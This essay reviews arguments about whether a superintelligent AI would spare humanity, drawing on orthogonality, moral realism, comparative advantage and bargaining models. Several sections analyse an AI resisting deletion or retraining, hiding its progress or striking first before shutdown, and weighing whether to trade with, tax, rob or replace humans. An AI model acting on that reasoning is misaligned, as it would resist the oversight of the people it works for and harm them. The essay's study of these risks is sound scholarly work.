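Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard case for existential risk from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To get out of our control, an AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. The second premise holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. General intelligence includes reflecting on goals, they argue, since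 humans do it all the time. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good use of a life, and stop. They ask why a mind that exceeds ours in almost everything would be unable to do the same.

Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general's final goal is still to win the war, and pessimists expect a superintelligence to change its instrumental goals in this way. The person who stops counting sand is a better example because they give up a final goal.

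Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it an open question how often it would. But he argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If the paperclip AI asks itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges "better" by the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal. Dung, in a short summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives an everyday version of the argument. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who might join the other side.

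Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip AI and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The paperclip AI was always willing to give up its goal, but only if doing so would lead to more paperclips. Obeying would, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this may not work on an AI with a decision theory designed to resist blackmail.

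The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant machine built to make paperclips couldn't recognize that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier aim, then pursue that". Häggström later admitted that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. If links 1 to 4 of the chain are true, no sufficiently intelligent mind can have such a goal.

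He calls those four links together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is skeptical of it, but he gives it some probability and concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion of a middle possibility. Under the Tall Order, an AI that reflects on its goal ends up with the same goal wherever it starts, while under the orthogonality thesis it can settle on almost any goal. Reflection might instead lead to one of a handful of goals, some good for us and some terrible, and developers would have to make sure that the AI started near a good one.

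Humans seem unlike the paperclip AI, since people do change what they live for. Häggström thinks this may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence, because most of us have no clear idea what our final goals are. Dung suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems doubtful, because hunger strikers override the drive for food on principle, and some of them die. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and AIs may differ here, is safer, but then we can't infer much from human examples about whether AIs would change their goals.

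Goal preservation would protect a good goal as well as a bad one. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and guaranteed no consequences. Yudkowsky's refusal to take a pill that would make him enjoy murder rests on the same reasoning. Sekatskaya argues that a superintelligence able to delete its concern for humans might choose to keep it for the same reason, if the concern was really its own.

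She doubts that developers can produce such concern by force. She thinks an AI that accepts human values only because its makers threaten to modify it will treat those values as outside constraints and look for a way around them. This argument applies to an AI that already has other goals to protect, but training might also shape what the AI cares about in the first place, much as genes and upbringing shape what we care about without our consent.

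### Knowing what is right without being moved by it

In *Orthogonality*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue briefly for the orthogonality thesis. A competent person who has to sell microscopic titanium cubes to feed their family will work out how to make the cubes efficiently, and won't quit because cubes are boring. The same planning would work in a mind with no family, where the calculation of how to get the most cubes directly controls what the mind does. They conclude that if a mind could pursue a goal in exchange for payment, some other mind could pursue that goal for its own sake.

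The cube maker could "ace a written exam on ethics", because it can calculate which act is best. But the answer wouldn't control its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an alien that could learn to predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at without ever finding anything funny.

This is a good argument that such minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim more than that, since they say the thesis leaves open how easy any particular goal is to instill. But the argument assumes that a mind could work out what is right without being moved by it, and some philosophers deny this. Moral internalism is the view that if you sincerely judge that you ought to do something, you necessarily have some motivation to do it. If that is true, a superintelligence that knew the moral truths couldn't be indifferent to them.

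In the survey that Dung cites, 41.18% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards the opposite view, externalism. The optimist needs both realism and internalism to be true. If philosophers' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. If so, the share is lower.

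Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and even if moral judgement did motivate it, its interest in paperclips could be stronger. Dung assumes the strong version to give the argument its best chance.

Strong internalism doesn't rule out an AI that says the right things about morality and doesn't act on them. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice, but feel no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists don't usually deny that there could be such a person. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. They would have to say the same about an AI that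 declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make the AI any less dangerous. Strong internalism makes link 3 true by definition, but it makes link 2 much harder to establish, because "knowing" a moral truth now includes being moved by it, and we can't assume that intelligence is enough for that.

### Whether moral learning comes with the rest

Another objection to the orthogonality thesis concerns how minds learn. Dung discusses a 2020 argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, developers who tried to build a superintelligence without moral sensitivity would damage its other abilities.

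Dung's summary mentions a similar historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, Werner Heisenberg being perhaps the most striking exception, and most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria. This is suggestive, but Einstein and many of the others who left were Jewish and didn't need unusual moral insight to see what was wrong with Nazism.

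Railton claims that moral ability would normally come with a superintelligence's other abilities, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It conflicts only with the stronger reading that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against.

Dung replies that Railton's argument is about the ability to reason morally, while the thesis is about final goals. A superintelligence could be the best moral reasoner and use the results only to predict people. This reply holds if moral learning produces only a skill. But a mind might also come to care about others while learning to deal with them, and then it would have better goals as well as more skill. Dung says that undermining the thesis would require showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. A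 strong form of Railton's hypothesis would show this, if established.

Dung sees some evidence the other way in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system to earn as much reward as possible. They can train it to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. But these are narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train a wide range of real-world abilities with just any reward. (Which goals training tends to produce is a further question, and reward may be a poor guide to it.)

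### What morality might ask for

The last link gets less attention than the others, perhaps because people assume that a perfectly moral being would treat them well. Hendrycks discusses some of the main moral theories that an AI might arrive at. A utilitarian AI, which wants as much pleasure as possible for all sentient beings, might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that get more pleasure from the same resources. Bostrom has described a similar outcome, in which a superintelligence turns as much matter as it can into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram, which would be very different from a human brain.

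A Kantian AI, which treats every reasoning being as an end and never merely as a means, wouldn't lie to us or kill us. But Hendrycks points out that it wouldn't have to care whether our lives went well in a world that AIs increasingly designed for themselves. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society without knowing what position you will have in it, which should protect the worst off. But people who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they might be animals such as cows, and an AI might likewise leave out humans.

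These examples don't show that moral truths are likely to be bad for us. Most moral views that people hold forbid killing innocent people who want to live, so if the AI's conclusions were anything like ordinary morality, we would be fairly safe. But the argument relies on the AI seeing much further than we do, which makes it harder to be confident that it would agree with us. The consequence for developers, according to Sekatskaya, is that an AI will be morally obliged to disobey its instructions if there are objective moral truths and it discovers that the instructions contradict them.

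Some people answer that if the right thing is bad for us, we shouldn't complain. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, perhaps without anyone coming to harm, and that it would then be odd to call it a risk. Dung says we probably ought not to resist. They may be right, but the conclusion has changed from "humans will be safe" to "whatever happens to humans will be right", and many people reassured by the first won't be reassured by the second.

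Bentham's Bulldog accepts something like the second conclusion. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), they argue that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and should follow the moral truths, if there are any, even if those truths seem alien to us. They hope for a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs decide what to do with the rest. But they don't expect intelligence alone to make AIs find and follow the moral truths, and they think it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world. Before handing over control, they want strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals, and they would first test the AIs on something smaller, such as running a company.

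## Would it gain by trading with humans, even if it were better at everything?

An AI that cared about neither our wishes nor morality might still find us useful as trading partners. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made this result, called comparative advantage, famous in 1817. Optimists use it to answer the objection that a superintelligence would have no reason to buy from us what it could do better itself.

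In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains the result with two imaginary countries, although he thinks the result doesn't protect humans. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 30 + 20 = 50 hours.

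Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both still end up with 30 of each. But Freedonia works only 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania only 45.

The explanation is opportunity cost, which is what you give up by doing one thing instead of another. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs. So Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, even though it takes longer than Freedonia to make one. Trading a hot dog for any number of buns between 1.5 and 2.25 leaves both countries better off, and in this example they trade it for 2.

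### Scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith probably gives the best version of the optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task. But he imagines a venture capitalist who hires a secretary despite being the faster typist, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith compares the investor's limited hours to AI's limited computing power.

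In another of Smith's examples, the same computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. An hour's appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. If there is enough computing power for only one of the jobs, the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, for a total of $2,200. Moving the AI to the clinic would add $800 to the value of the appointment but lose $2,000 of engineering.

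People often object that computing power will become so cheap that none of this matters. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from its AIs, so the opportunity cost of using them keeps rising. His reply requires each additional chip to have something sufficiently valuable to do. Suppose there is computing power for a second job, and the best engineering project left is worth $700. The AI should then see the patient after all, since that is worth $1,000, and the project and the human doctor would together produce only $900.

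Smith says only that plentiful, well-paid work for humans is possible, and that it depends on a limit that applies to AIs but not to humans. Computing power is such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need it too. If energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AIs might bid up its price until other people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts energy will be the only bottleneck, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that humans need.

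### Wages and the cost of living

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not how much the job will pay. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that humans could keep their comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task.

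Barnett uses a standard model in which output depends on labor *L*, capital *K* and technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ, where *L* is labor, *K* is capital and *A* is productivity. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, if AIs multiply the supply of labor by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 40% of their old level (10^−0.4 ≈ 0.40). If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to their old level. But production also needs land, and the supply of land is nearly fixed. Including land might reduce *b* to 0.3, in which case wages fall to about 79% of their old level even if capital grows tenfold.

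Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doesn't expect it to do so forever, because productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. In the past, wages couldn't stay below the cost of keeping a worker alive, since workers would starve and labor would become scarce. AIs remove this limit because they can work without food. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

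The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Humans and AIs don't simply specialize, because a growing economy needs more of every essential kind of work. Any essential kind left to humans alone would limit growth, so AIs eventually do all of them, sometimes alongside humans.

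Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 8 × 10²⁷ for 8 billion people. Computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴, by one estimate. If pay were proportional to these amounts, almost all income would go to the owners of computers. But workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could set up an AI-free zone and produce what they produce today. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

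Horses are the standard example of workers who came to cost more than they earned. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a farm with one horse, one tractor and three acres to plow each day. In a day the horse can plow 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of hauling, and the tractor can plow 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, since it gives up 5 ton-miles per acre while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time for 10 more ton-miles of paid hauling. But if that hauling earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better without it.

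For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 by 1833, but people then needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then engines became good enough to replace horses in nearly all their work. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. So although past machines created new jobs for humans, we can infer less from this than we might hope about a machine that can do the new jobs too.

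Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that humans are in a much better position than horses were. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at everything, so there was little to gain from dividing up the work. If Freedonia were exactly twice as fast as Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, neither would gain from trade. But AIs might be worth a thousand human programmers and only two human economists. Unlike horses, humans can also use new technology such as tractors. And humans own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on things that other humans make. Tabarrok grants that what humans make could become so cheap that their wages fall anyway, and that capable robots would weaken his argument.

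Economists disagree about which human advantages will last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that humans could keep essential physical jobs indefinitely if automating those jobs takes enough computing power and the supply of computing power has a limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the advantage humans get from physical experience "strictly provisional", because AIs that simulate the physical world may acquire it. In a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a human can earn more than an AI that is far better in every domain, if the human coordinates well enough. But in one of the paper's simulations, as the AIs improve, the coordinators keep their jobs while more productive humans lose theirs.

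I would put more weight on ownership than on any particular human skill.

Someone whose labor is worth nothing can still live comfortably on rent, dividends or a state pension, and Barnett stresses that wages below subsistence needn't mean anyone starves. But this only works if the AIs and whoever controls them respect people's property.

### Trading compared with taking

The argument about jobs assumes secure property rights. Smith assumes that humans own the AIs, and he lists AIs demanding to own themselves as one thing that could go wrong. People sometimes also apply comparative advantage to a different question, whether humans would survive alongside a superintelligence that could overpower them.

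*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only to parties who can choose to be left alone, and horses never had that choice. The post imagines an evil Ricardo from a mirror universe, whose model has England's dictator conquer Portugal and force everyone there to work. The dictator should still divide the work between the countries efficiently, but the alternative for the Portuguese is death instead of self-sufficiency.

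Comparative advantage supports the claim that an AI would do better by trading with us than by ignoring us. The situation premise also requires trading to be better than taking what we have. An AI could do both, as European colonists did when they bought furs from Native Americans and took their land.

Ricardo knew that his result depended on resources staying where they were. In the chapter that the Mises Institute reproduces, he says that if capital and labor could move freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, which is better at both in his example. Land and energy can move from human use to AI use in much the same way. Yudkowsky makes a related point about labor. The hot dog arithmetic assumes that labor continues to exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the Sylvanians will have enough to live on.

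Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much more an AI could gain by taking humans' resources than by trading with them. In its example, a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human swaps a video for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI had instead taken the 10,000 joules that the human spent on the video, it could have made 500 videos.

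If the human makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while taking the human's energy would give it 1,000,000. If the AI risked losing only the trade, it would gain on average from any attempt to take the energy that had better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Armstrong suggests it would try even at 1 in 50,000, but that doesn't follow from these figures for a single day. He adds that countries rarely have such extreme advantages over each other, and that much of a country's value lies in people and infrastructure that an invasion would damage. He concludes that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with humans if they already have some guarantee against being robbed, but doesn't provide that guarantee.

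This example uses invented numbers to work out when an AI would gain more by trading with humans than by taking their resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Suppose an AI could either redirect that much power to its computers by taking over the land and energy that people use, or buy all the work humans do with goods that take it 20 gigawatts to produce. The table gives the AI's gain in each year, compared with leaving humans alone and buying nothing.

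| Power the AI needs to replace one person's work | Power to replace everyone's work | Gain from trading | Gain from taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watts | 8,000 GW | 7,980 GW | 800 GW |
| 100 watts | 800 GW | 780 GW | 800 GW |
| 10 watts | 80 GW | 60 GW | 800 GW |

An AI that needs 1,000 watts to replace a person gains about ten times as much from trading with that person as from taking their resources. At 100 watts the two options are nearly equal, and at 10 watts taking is worth about thirteen times as much as trading. This is a problem for an argument that assumes a sufficiently intelligent AI, because a more capable AI would presumably need less power to do our work, while we would need as much food as before.

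The figure of 800 gigawatts is also low, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that falls on a field, and people use energy for much more than food. On the other hand, the table leaves out the drawbacks of taking, such as resistance, legal penalties and the loss of future partners' trust. Those drawbacks could reverse the result, but they are a separate reason for the AI to leave us alone and don't follow from comparative advantage.

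### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligence would trade with us, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. The idea is that ants are too weak to have anything we want, and if they did, we would just take it.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* that this gets the reason wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend cracks in hard-to-reach places, chase other insects off crops, and look for smoke inside walls. We couldn't get most of this by force, because killing ants and taking their crumbs wouldn't get the work done. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so we could pay it with roughly $5 worth of sugar. In return, it might clean the floor of a small cafeteria, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge.

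According to Grace, the main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't tell them what we want or get them to understand that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. None of this applies to humans and AIs. People already give AIs detailed instructions in ordinary language, and an AI could just as easily make us an offer. So a large difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade, despite the comparison with ants.

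The ant example isn't much of an argument for optimism either. Ants can do things that we can't do cheaply ourselves, and Grace accepts that humans may eventually have nothing like that to offer a superintelligence. If a tiny robot could clean pipes for less than the price of the sugar we would pay the ants, we would have no reason to hire them, however well we could talk to them. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, connects the ants to Restrepo's model. An AGI would have opportunity costs by definition, so the remaining question is how much human work would be worth to it.

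Trading takes time even when both sides can talk. In the hot dog example, arranging the swap takes no time. But if a superintelligence could do a job in five seconds and needed six to explain it to a human and check the result, it wouldn't hire the human even if the human worked for free.

Grace points out that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood us, we might offer them a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house. An AI that wanted a piece of land could make a similar offer to the people living there, but how good the offer was would depend on what the AI could do if they refused.

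## Would it bargain when it could simply take?

Comparative advantage gives an AI no reason to prefer trading with people to robbing them, but the losses from a fight might. Fighting uses up resources and destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides can see roughly how a fight would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and share what they save.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) compares war with bargaining between countries. He imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with an equal split, or any other split that gives each more than $30.

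More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*ᴬ to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*ᴮ. Since both costs are positive, there is always a range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

Barnett uses this reasoning to argue that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably negotiate with us. He accepts that war is possible, but sees no good reason to expect the usual obstacles to a settlement to arise between humans and AIs. Billionaires pay wages to much poorer workers, and some countries with almost no army live in peace beside neighbors that could conquer them. Barnett thinks the strong compromise with the weak because war would usually leave the strong worse off, not because they are generous.

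This argument doesn't require the AI to care about people, only to want resources and prefer not to waste them, so it covers a very wide range of goals. But the settlement it predicts might not leave people enough to live on. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war over 100 units of resources, and each side would lose 2 units by fighting. The AI expects to gain 97 units from the war, so it will never accept a deal that leaves humans with more than 3. If keeping everyone alive takes 5 units, the AI will reject any deal that gives humans enough to survive. A more capable AI would presumably be more certain to win and would lose less by fighting, which pushes the most that humans can get towards zero.

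### Why some bargains fail

Fearon gives two main explanations for how rational leaders could end up at war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both sides in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Talking may not help, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, the Russians would have had no reason to believe the Japanese if they had announced how good their forces were. If the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

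In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this problem would be especially bad between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyze the same information in very different ways. A superintelligence might estimate its chances of winning very accurately, but humans would still have to believe its estimate.

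Fearon's other explanation is that the two sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. He describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. When people deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation often stops them from cheating, but it doesn't work here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

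(Some disputes are also over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war by itself, because the two sides can usually add money to the deal or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really problems of trust as well.)

Trust is hardest to establish when one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war this year would cost each side $20, and the winner would take the money for both years. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now, but the AI is improving, and by next year their chance will be only 10%. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to the humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most $100 this year. Next year a war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 to them, so the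 AI could keep everything and they still wouldn't fight. Peace is therefore worth at most $100 to the humans, which is less than the $120 they expect from fighting now, so they attack.

Both sides lose by this. War is worth only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = $40 to the AI, so both would prefer a deal that gave humans $140 and the AI $60. But at least $40 of the humans' share would have to come next year, and by then nothing would make the AI pay it. Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

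With AI, the "attack" could be shutting the system down while people still can. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its progress or strike first. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power quickly as developers add data and computing power, and perhaps as AIs improve themselves. He recommends, among other things, capping increases in their capabilities.

Greater intelligence might also help solve the problem if it let AIs find new ways to make binding promises. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AIs could construct deals that prevent wars, provided the humans involved trust the AIs. But when the AI is itself the rival, humans don't start with that trust.

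### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that a superintelligence might hold back even if humans had very little power over it. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans produce, to make paperclips. He then makes the humans' position worse in four steps.

Governments can still punish the AI for stealing the zinc. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and gets away with it, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and governments punish it. If humans would lose less by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI than by letting the theft go, the threat of punishment is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose more, the AI knows that they will let the theft go, so it steals.

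In the case with rivals, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs are just as strong, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, it gets *S* once and then a smaller amount, *s*, in every later period. If it takes only part of the zinc, people stay, and it gets *T* every period. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. The AI therefore never pays for zinc, and the remaining question is how much it takes.

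That depends on the AI's patience, which the model represents by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the AI values a unit of zinc in the next period as much as 0.9 units now, and a unit in the period after that as much as 0.81. Taking *T* forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). So the AI takes only part of the zinc when

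*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the AI gains now by stealing everything, and the left-hand side reflects what it loses later. With *S* = 10, *T* = 7 and *s* = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 3, so δ has to be at least 0.375. An AI could therefore hold back even if it valued the next period less than half as much as this one.

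**A single dominant AI.** People may have nowhere to go because one AI is far stronger than the rest or the AIs have agreed not to compete. The same condition applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more zinc. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who do better by taxing a country for decades than by stripping it once. Thompson argues that a superintelligence should be more patient than any human ruler because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage production.

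Thompson accepts that an AI in this position might enslave people. He expects it to give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output. This would be better than extinction, but most people wouldn't consider it safe.

**Payment in advance.** In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Humans respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI can seize this small amount for a payoff of *s*, ignore humans for a payoff of *I*, or pay them in advance to produce more for a payoff of *E*, where *E* > *I* > *s*. Because the zinc arrives later, *E* is multiplied by a discount factor β, and the AI pays if β*E* ≥ *I*. If *E* is 6 and *I* is 5, β has to be at least about 0.83. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

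The argument is clever because it shows that people with no weapons, allies or government can still have something to bargain with. But it works only if enough people keep their production down, including those who could live more comfortably by producing a little extra. It also assumes that only humans can provide future zinc. Although an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up, it could take the mine and do the digging itself.

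### When the AI can replace people

The last two cases, in which humans have neither governments nor rival AIs to protect them, depend heavily on the AI needing what humans produce. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote that appeals to comparative advantage. But if machines could produce more zinc than people from the same land and energy, the AI could replace people with machines instead of taxing or robbing them.

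The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, adds that option. Suppose replacing humans costs the AI *K* once, which covers building the machines and overcoming any resistance. Afterwards the AI gets *R* every period. Replacing people is then worth *R*/(1 − δ) − *K*, and taxing them is worth *T*/(1 − δ), as before. Replacement wins when

(*R* − *T*)/(1 − δ) > *K*

Let *R* be 8, slightly more than the 7 that the AI gets from taxing people, and let *K* be 20. Then 1/(1 − δ) must exceed 20, so δ must be above 0.95. This table compares the three options for AIs with different amounts of patience, using the same values of *S*, *T* and *s* as before.

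| δ | Steal everything | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 208 | 700 | 780 |

The least patient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and the most patient one replaces them. So Thompson's reason for optimism, that a superintelligence with no natural lifespan would care a great deal about the distant future, works against humans once machines can do their work slightly better. Increasing the replacement cost *K* only raises the threshold. If *K* is 200 instead of 20, the AI does better by replacing people when δ is above 0.995. As long as *R* is greater than *T*, a patient enough AI will replace people at any finite cost.

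If *R* is no greater than *T*, the AI never replaces people, however patient it is. So a lot depends on whether human workers, once left enough to live on, produce more for the AI than machines would with the same resources. This could easily be true for a while. But an AI that finds replacement not worthwhile today can tax people and reconsider later, and as its technology improves, *R* should rise and *K* should fall.

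An AI that replaced people's work wouldn't have to kill them, but it would no longer have the reason Thompson's model gives it for keeping them alive. Thompson briefly discusses an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs and suggests that it would have little reason to steal. If its activities harmed people as a side effect, they might be able to pay it to stop, and he argues that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But however much they were willing to pay, they might not have anything the AI wants. A self-sufficient AI might also want the land and energy that people use, even if it had no use for anything they make.

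### Contracts and property for AIs

People could also try to change the incentives for conflict before any AI becomes that powerful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards violence, and that giving AIs some of the rights corporations have could make peace the better choice for both.

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company can delete or retrain it at will. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would rather have a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its own goals after the owner deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. And since governments would help the owner, the AI has a reason to disable humanity in general.

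Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. So both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on how the payoffs rank. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

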